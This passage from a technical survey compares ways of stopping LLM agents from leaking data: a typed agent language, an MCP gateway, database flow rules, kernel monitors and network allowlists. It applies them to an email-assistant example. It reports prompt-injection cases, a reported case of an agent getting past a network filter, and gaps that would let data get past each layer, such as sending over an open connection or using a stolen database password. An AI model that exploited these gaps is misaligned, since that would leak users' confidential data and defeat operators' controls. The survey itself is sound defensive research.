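In the paper's main example, an agent compiles bibliographies. It may search DBLP (a database of computer science papers), fetch an entry and append it to a file. It cannot use Haskell's general function for writing files, and only the fetching function can create an entry that the file will accept, so the agent cannot add a citation it made up. Across 100 tasks, ELBA produced 925 citations, none of them incorrect, while an ordinary agent with a web search tool produced 1,002, of which 19 were incorrect.

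For IFC, ELBA uses LIO, an existing Haskell library that keeps a context label and checks it at run time before each write. The type check ensures that the agent's program has only effects that LIO controls, so the program cannot skip the label check. If the developer of Alex's assistant had declared only reading and sending email, ELBA would reject a program that contacted a chart service.

ELBA therefore enforces instrumentation and mediation for everything written in the language, and it keeps labels during a run. A proof shows that any property the type system guarantees for ordinary programs also holds for programs with agent-written parts. The proof requires the whole application to be in the language, including the code that retries failed steps, so developers would have to rewrite most existing agents. It also relies on the compiler and the developer's tool library, and the label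 checks rely on correct labels at the sources. The types do not cover what a tool does on another computer or in another language, as with the Python tools ELBA called in the AgentDojo tests.

ELBA took about three times as long as CaMeL on AgentDojo, mainly because it calls the model again as new data comes in. Retries after a failed type check took only 3.4% of the running time, and 7 of 2,688 runs failed because the model kept writing programs with type errors. The policies reduced task completion more than the language did. Without an attack, ELBA completed 8 to 10 of the 21 Slack tasks with policies on, depending on the model, and 14 to 18 with policies off.

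### A gateway in front of the tools

*Securing MCP-based Agent Workflows* (Ntousakis, 2026), a master's thesis at Brown University, puts the check in a gateway named SAMOS. The user lists the gateway in the client's configuration file in place of the MCP servers, so the client sends its tool calls to the gateway. Each tool has one annotation for the confidentiality of what it reads and another for the confidentiality of where it writes, each set to "high" or "low". The gateway stores one confidentiality level for the session, updates it after each call and refuses calls that break the policy. The client doesn't have to store labels or enforce the gateway's decisions.

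The thesis has one case study, the attack on GitHub's MCP server that Invariant Labs demonstrated. Once the agent has read a public issue, SAMOS refuses its request to read a private repository, so the private data never reaches the model. The rule would also block a user's legitimate request to compare a public issue with private code. Ntousakis reports no detection rate or overhead.

Labelling whole tools takes little work but is crude. GitHub's file-reading tool opens both public and private repositories, so no single label fits it. Ntousakis suggests that the tool could return a label with each result, or that its developers could split it into two tools. Alex's assistant has the same problem with both its reading tool, which would give Priya's and Marco's emails the same level, and its sending tool, which can reach anyone.

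SAMOS instruments and mediates MCP calls and keeps a label for the session. It relies on the tools behaving properly and the annotations being correct. It doesn't cover shell commands that the client runs itself, or calls to servers that the user added directly to the configuration file. To cover those cases, an operator needs a control that doesn't depend on the client's configuration.

### Rules inside the database

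A tool outside the database can hardly work out the combined label of all the rows that make up a total, but the database has the necessary information while it runs the query. *Data Flow Control* (Summers and Wu, 2026) uses this information to enforce rules on how records may combine.

A rule lists source tables, a sink table, a condition, and what to do if the condition fails. A layer called Passant rewrites each query so that the database tests the condition when it runs the query. The main example is an agent that works out tax deductions from a table of receipts. US tax law limits the deduction for a business meal to 50%, so one rule removes any new expense that derives from a meal receipt and exceeds that limit. Access control could not enforce this limit, because the agent has to read every receipt. Another rule stops the agent from inventing expenses by cancelling any write to the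 expenses table that does not derive from a receipt.

Recording the full origin of every result can make a query take up to 10,000 times as long. Passant avoids keeping this record, and *Agentic Data Environments* (2026) reports almost no overhead on five database systems. DAPLab, the Columbia University laboratory behind the project, reports that adding a rule increased one query's running time from 100 milliseconds to 100.11. The laboratory also asked two language models to judge whether queries broke the meal rule. Half of the queries did, so the models, which were right at most 50% of the time, did no better than guessing.

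This layer can enforce restrictions on records as a query combines them, and it mediates writes to protected tables. It depends on the rules and the columns they refer to being correct. Passant rewrites queries before they reach the database, so an agent with its own database password could bypass it. The operator therefore has to keep database passwords from the agent.

The rules also apply to one query at a time. *Please Don't Kill My Vibe* (2025), an earlier paper from the project, points out that a series of queries can break a rule even if no single query does. For example, an agent could copy receipts into a temporary table and fill in the expenses from there. DAPLab leaves this case to future work. The database also loses track of data that passes through the model. If Alex's assistant reads Priya's figures and writes back a summary, the database receives new text with no connection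 to the original rows.

*Environment Steering* (Summers, Raghunath and colleagues, 2026) moves the rules into the software around the agent. Its system treats each tool call as a proposed new row in a table and checks that row against the rules before the tool runs. If a call breaks a rule, the system returns an explanation of which rule was broken and where the agent can find acceptable data. On the AgentDyn benchmark, an agent using Qwen3 235B completed 61% of its tasks with this system, and no attack succeeded. The explanations raised task completion by 6.5% compared with no defence, while ending the run at the first violation reduced it by 36.2%.

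Some AgentDyn documents contain both an injection and information the task needs, and the system relies on a language model's judgement to handle them. The system also does not cover flows inside a tool or across several steps. The move gives the rules access to prompts and tool results, but the rules then depend on the host to report each call.

### Labels in the operating-system kernel

The kernel is the core of the operating system. Programs have to go through it to open files, start other programs or use the network, so a check there also covers scripts that the agent starts. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ActPlane*, describe a monitor based on eBPF, a Linux feature for running small, verified programs inside the kernel. Like Flume, it labels processes and files:

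1. Before the agent starts, a trusted process loads rules that the agent cannot change.
2. A process that reads a protected file, such as a file of passwords, acquires that file's label.
3. The label spreads to any program the process starts and any file it writes, and from there to any process that reads the file.
4. If a labelled process attempts a forbidden operation, such as connecting to an outside address, the kernel either blocks the operation or kills the process. ActPlane then explains the rule to the agent.

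Zheng and colleagues tested ActPlane on 190 sequences of coding work, of which 114 broke a project's rules. It detected 77.2% of the violations, compared with 34% to 40% for a language-model filter, a pattern matcher for tool calls and a version of FIDES. The difference came mainly from violations hidden in scripts and other programs. After a model revised the rules that had missed violations, ActPlane detected 94.7% on the same sequences.

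These figures are weak evidence about data leaks, because many of the rules cover matters like running tests before saving a code change. In the larger collection the researchers drew the rules from, fewer than 1% of the clauses dealt with network operations.

Zheng and colleagues also ran 361 workplace and personal-assistant tasks. Without ActPlane, the agent did something unsafe in 106 of them, and ActPlane stopped the unsafe action in 78 of those (74%). It also intervened in 16% of the tasks that the agent had completed safely without it. The unsafe actions it missed included uploads and database changes inside a service, and chat messages that involved no forbidden file or process operation. It could likewise miss a reply to Marco containing Priya's figures. With 32 rules, ActPlane slowed a replayed agent session by 1.9% and a large software build by 6.5%. With 100 rules, the overhead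 stayed below 8.4%.

*ContractWarden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) compared ActPlane with the paper's own kernel monitor on 19 security properties. ActPlane passed nine and failed three, and the other seven were partial, unsupported or not directly comparable. One reason it fell short was that it had no check when a process sends data, so a process could connect to an outside address, read a secret and then send it over the open connection. This gap matters for agents because a host may keep a connection to its model provider open. However, Cui and colleagues ran ActPlane only once per property, and they chose properties that suit their own design.

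In ContractWarden, a person marks each listed file as "allow", "deny" or "no egress". A process that reads a "no egress" file can continue working but can no longer send anything over the network, even through an existing connection. The monitor passed all 570 runs of its designers' tests. It has no list of permitted destinations, so an agent that read a "no egress" file could not then contact a model on another company's servers.

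Cui and colleagues also measured much higher overheads, 33% to 179% for ActPlane and 12% to 62% for ContractWarden. These benchmarks did little except open, read and close files, while a real agent spends much of its time waiting for the model.

A kernel monitor enforces instrumentation and mediation for the operations it covers on one computer, and keeps labels on files. It relies on the kernel, the rules and the list of protected files being correct. If a script copies Alex's notes file, the copy inherits the label, whereas Agent libOS would not track a copy made outside its runtime. But if Priya's and Marco's emails reach the host over the same encrypted connection, the kernel cannot distinguish them.

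Zheng and colleagues write that ActPlane remedies label creep by starting a fresh subprocess, which clears inherited labels, but they also write that an agent cannot remove safety labels set by a higher authority. A developer who uses ActPlane for confidentiality should test whether a new subprocess can escape a restriction.

### A network that blocks by default

The simplest rule is an allowlist at the network boundary. The operator routes all of the agent's traffic through a firewall or proxy, which blocks any destination the operator has not listed. NVIDIA recommends placing such controls at every network boundary the agent touches and keeping them out of the agent's reach.

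A network boundary enforces mediation even when programs open their own connections, and it needs neither labels nor cooperation from the host. It depends on correct routing and a correct list of permitted destinations. It does not cover data that stays on the same computer, or what happens to data after it reaches a permitted destination. The filter can also have flaws, and OpenAI reported in September 2026 that an agent had got past a network filter.

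NVIDIA's team reports no detection rate. The team also obtained secrets through the chat, so NVIDIA recommends keeping permanent passwords away from the agent and issuing short-lived credentials with narrow permissions when a task needs them.

### What a firewall can do with an ACS policy

A firewall outside the agent cannot directly apply an ACS policy, because the policy refers to tools by names such as `send_email`, while the firewall handles connections to network hosts. Aviatrix, a network security vendor, offers a plugin that translates an ACS policy into rules for its own firewall. The company explains that ACS does not specify which host each tool contacts, so the operator has to supply that list or use a gateway that inspects the calls.

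Suppose that Alex's company supplies such a list. The firewall could then enforce only part of the policy:

| Tool | Host | Rule in the ACS policy | What the firewall can enforce |
|---|---|---|---|
| `read_email` | Mail server | Always allow | Allow the mail server |
| `send_email` | Mail server | Deny if a recipient may not read the context | Nothing further, since it already allows the mail server |
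| `web_search` | Search service | Allow only public search terms | Allow all searches or none |
| `draw_chart` | Not on the list | Allow only public data | Block every call |
| `read_notes` | None, because the tool runs locally | Read the label with the note | Nothing |

Write h(t) for the host that tool t contacts. A firewall that decides only by the agent's identity and the destination has to treat two tools alike whenever

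h(t₁) = h(t₂)

Here `read_email` and `send_email` share a host, so the firewall cannot block one without the other. The missing entry for `draw_chart` fails closed, and somebody will probably notice when charts stop working. An overly broad entry, such as one covering every host at a large cloud provider, fails open without any error.

Label rules are even harder to translate, because the right decision depends on what the agent has already read. In its plugin brief, Aviatrix says it plans to add human approvals and rules that tighten as the agent reads sensitive data. It also says its firewall cannot observe traffic between an agent and a local MCP server over standard input and output, because that traffic never enters the network.

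The same trade-off affects every layer. If Alex's assistant tries to send Marco the sales figures, each layer has different information on which to base a decision:

| Layer | Information about the reply to Marco | How data could avoid the layer |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted language | Text with the readers {Alex}, addressed to Marco | Through a program or tool outside the language |
| Tool gateway | A call to `send_email`, its arguments and the session's level | Through a shell or a server that the client contacts directly |
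| Database | At most, an earlier query that read the figures | Through the model, or a copy outside the database |
| Kernel | A process that has read certain files and is using the network | Through a service on another computer |
| Network boundary | An encrypted connection to the mail server | Through a permitted host |

An operator can give an outer boundary more information, for instance by letting it decrypt traffic and read the tool calls inside. The boundary then becomes a gateway and needs the same tool descriptions and labels as any other gateway. If the host supplies those labels, the host's mistakes also affect the boundary's decisions.

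### A combined design for the inbox

Several layers together can cover more than any one of them. A design for Alex's assistant could combine labels checked in the host, storage that refuses unlabelled writes and a network boundary open only to a gateway. It would work as follows:

1. The host, any scripts the assistant starts, and the window that displays answers all run in an isolated environment. Its only network route leads to the gateway.
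2. The gateway holds the mailbox password and forwards permitted requests to the mail server, the notes database and the model provider. Alex's company has agreed in advance that the provider may receive the data.
3. When the gateway delivers an email, it attaches the set of readers, taken from the sender and recipients. The host updates the context label, and the gateway keeps its own list of what it has delivered in that session.
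4. Before the assistant sends a message, the host submits the message and its sources to the policy engine, which runs as a separate program. If the labels allow it, the engine issues an approval for that exact text and those recipients.
5. The gateway forwards the message only if the approval matches it and covers everything on the gateway's own list.
6. Notes and saved conversations go into the database, which refuses any entry without a label and a list of sources.

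The database can also refuse an entry whose label is less restrictive than the combined label of its sources.

Suppose the assistant summarises Priya's email on Monday. The database stores the summary with its readers, {Alex, Priya}. On Thursday, the assistant reads the summary and then Marco's email, which leaves {Alex} as the only reader. The engine so does not approve a reply to Marco, and the gateway does not forward a reply without approval.

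The gateway can use its list to catch a failure that the engine cannot detect alone. If the host reports only Marco's email as a source, the engine issues an approval that covers only that email. But the gateway has also delivered Priya's summary in that session, so it rejects the message. This works only if every source comes through the gateway. An attachment that Alex adds directly would be missing from both lists.

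A script could also copy the figures to the local disk, where a later session might find them without a label. The company could delete the environment after each session or add a kernel monitor that labels the copy. Deletion is simpler if nothing on the disk needs to be kept.

The design still has label creep. After reading both emails, the assistant cannot answer Priya or Marco without asking Alex, as in the original inbox example. Using a separate session for each conversation would avoid this, as long as each session loads only the notes it needs.

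### Removing one layer at a time

Removing each part of the design while leaving the others in place shows which failure it prevents:

| Part removed | Failure that returns | Why the other parts do not stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Label check in the host | The assistant emails the figures to Marco | The labels are correct, but nothing compares them with the recipient, and email is a permitted route |
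| Refusal of unlabelled writes | Monday's summary loses its label, and Thursday's reply discloses the figures | If the default label is public, the engine and gateway both treat the summary as harmless |
| Network boundary | A script or a chart image sends the figures directly to an outside server | The data never reaches the engine or the gateway |
| Gateway, with the boundary open directly to the mail server | The host omits Priya's email from its report, and the engine approves the reply | Nobody has a separate list of what the assistant read, and the boundary permits the mail server |

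Removing the label check would stop all outgoing email, because the gateway would receive no approvals. The leak would return only if somebody turned off the approval requirement to restore email. An administrator under pressure might well do that, so changing the requirement should require a second person's agreement.

Without the gateway, the assistant may need the mailbox password itself. Any script in the same environment could then use that password to send email that the engine hasn't checked, and the boundary would allow the connection.

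No part of the design catches a label that is wrong at the source. Suppose Priya sends the figures to her team's mailing list, and the gateway looks up the list's members in an old directory that still includes Marco. Her email's label then contains the readers {Alex, Priya, Marco}. The database accepts the summary with that label, the engine approves the reply to Marco, and the gateway forwards the reply to the mail server.
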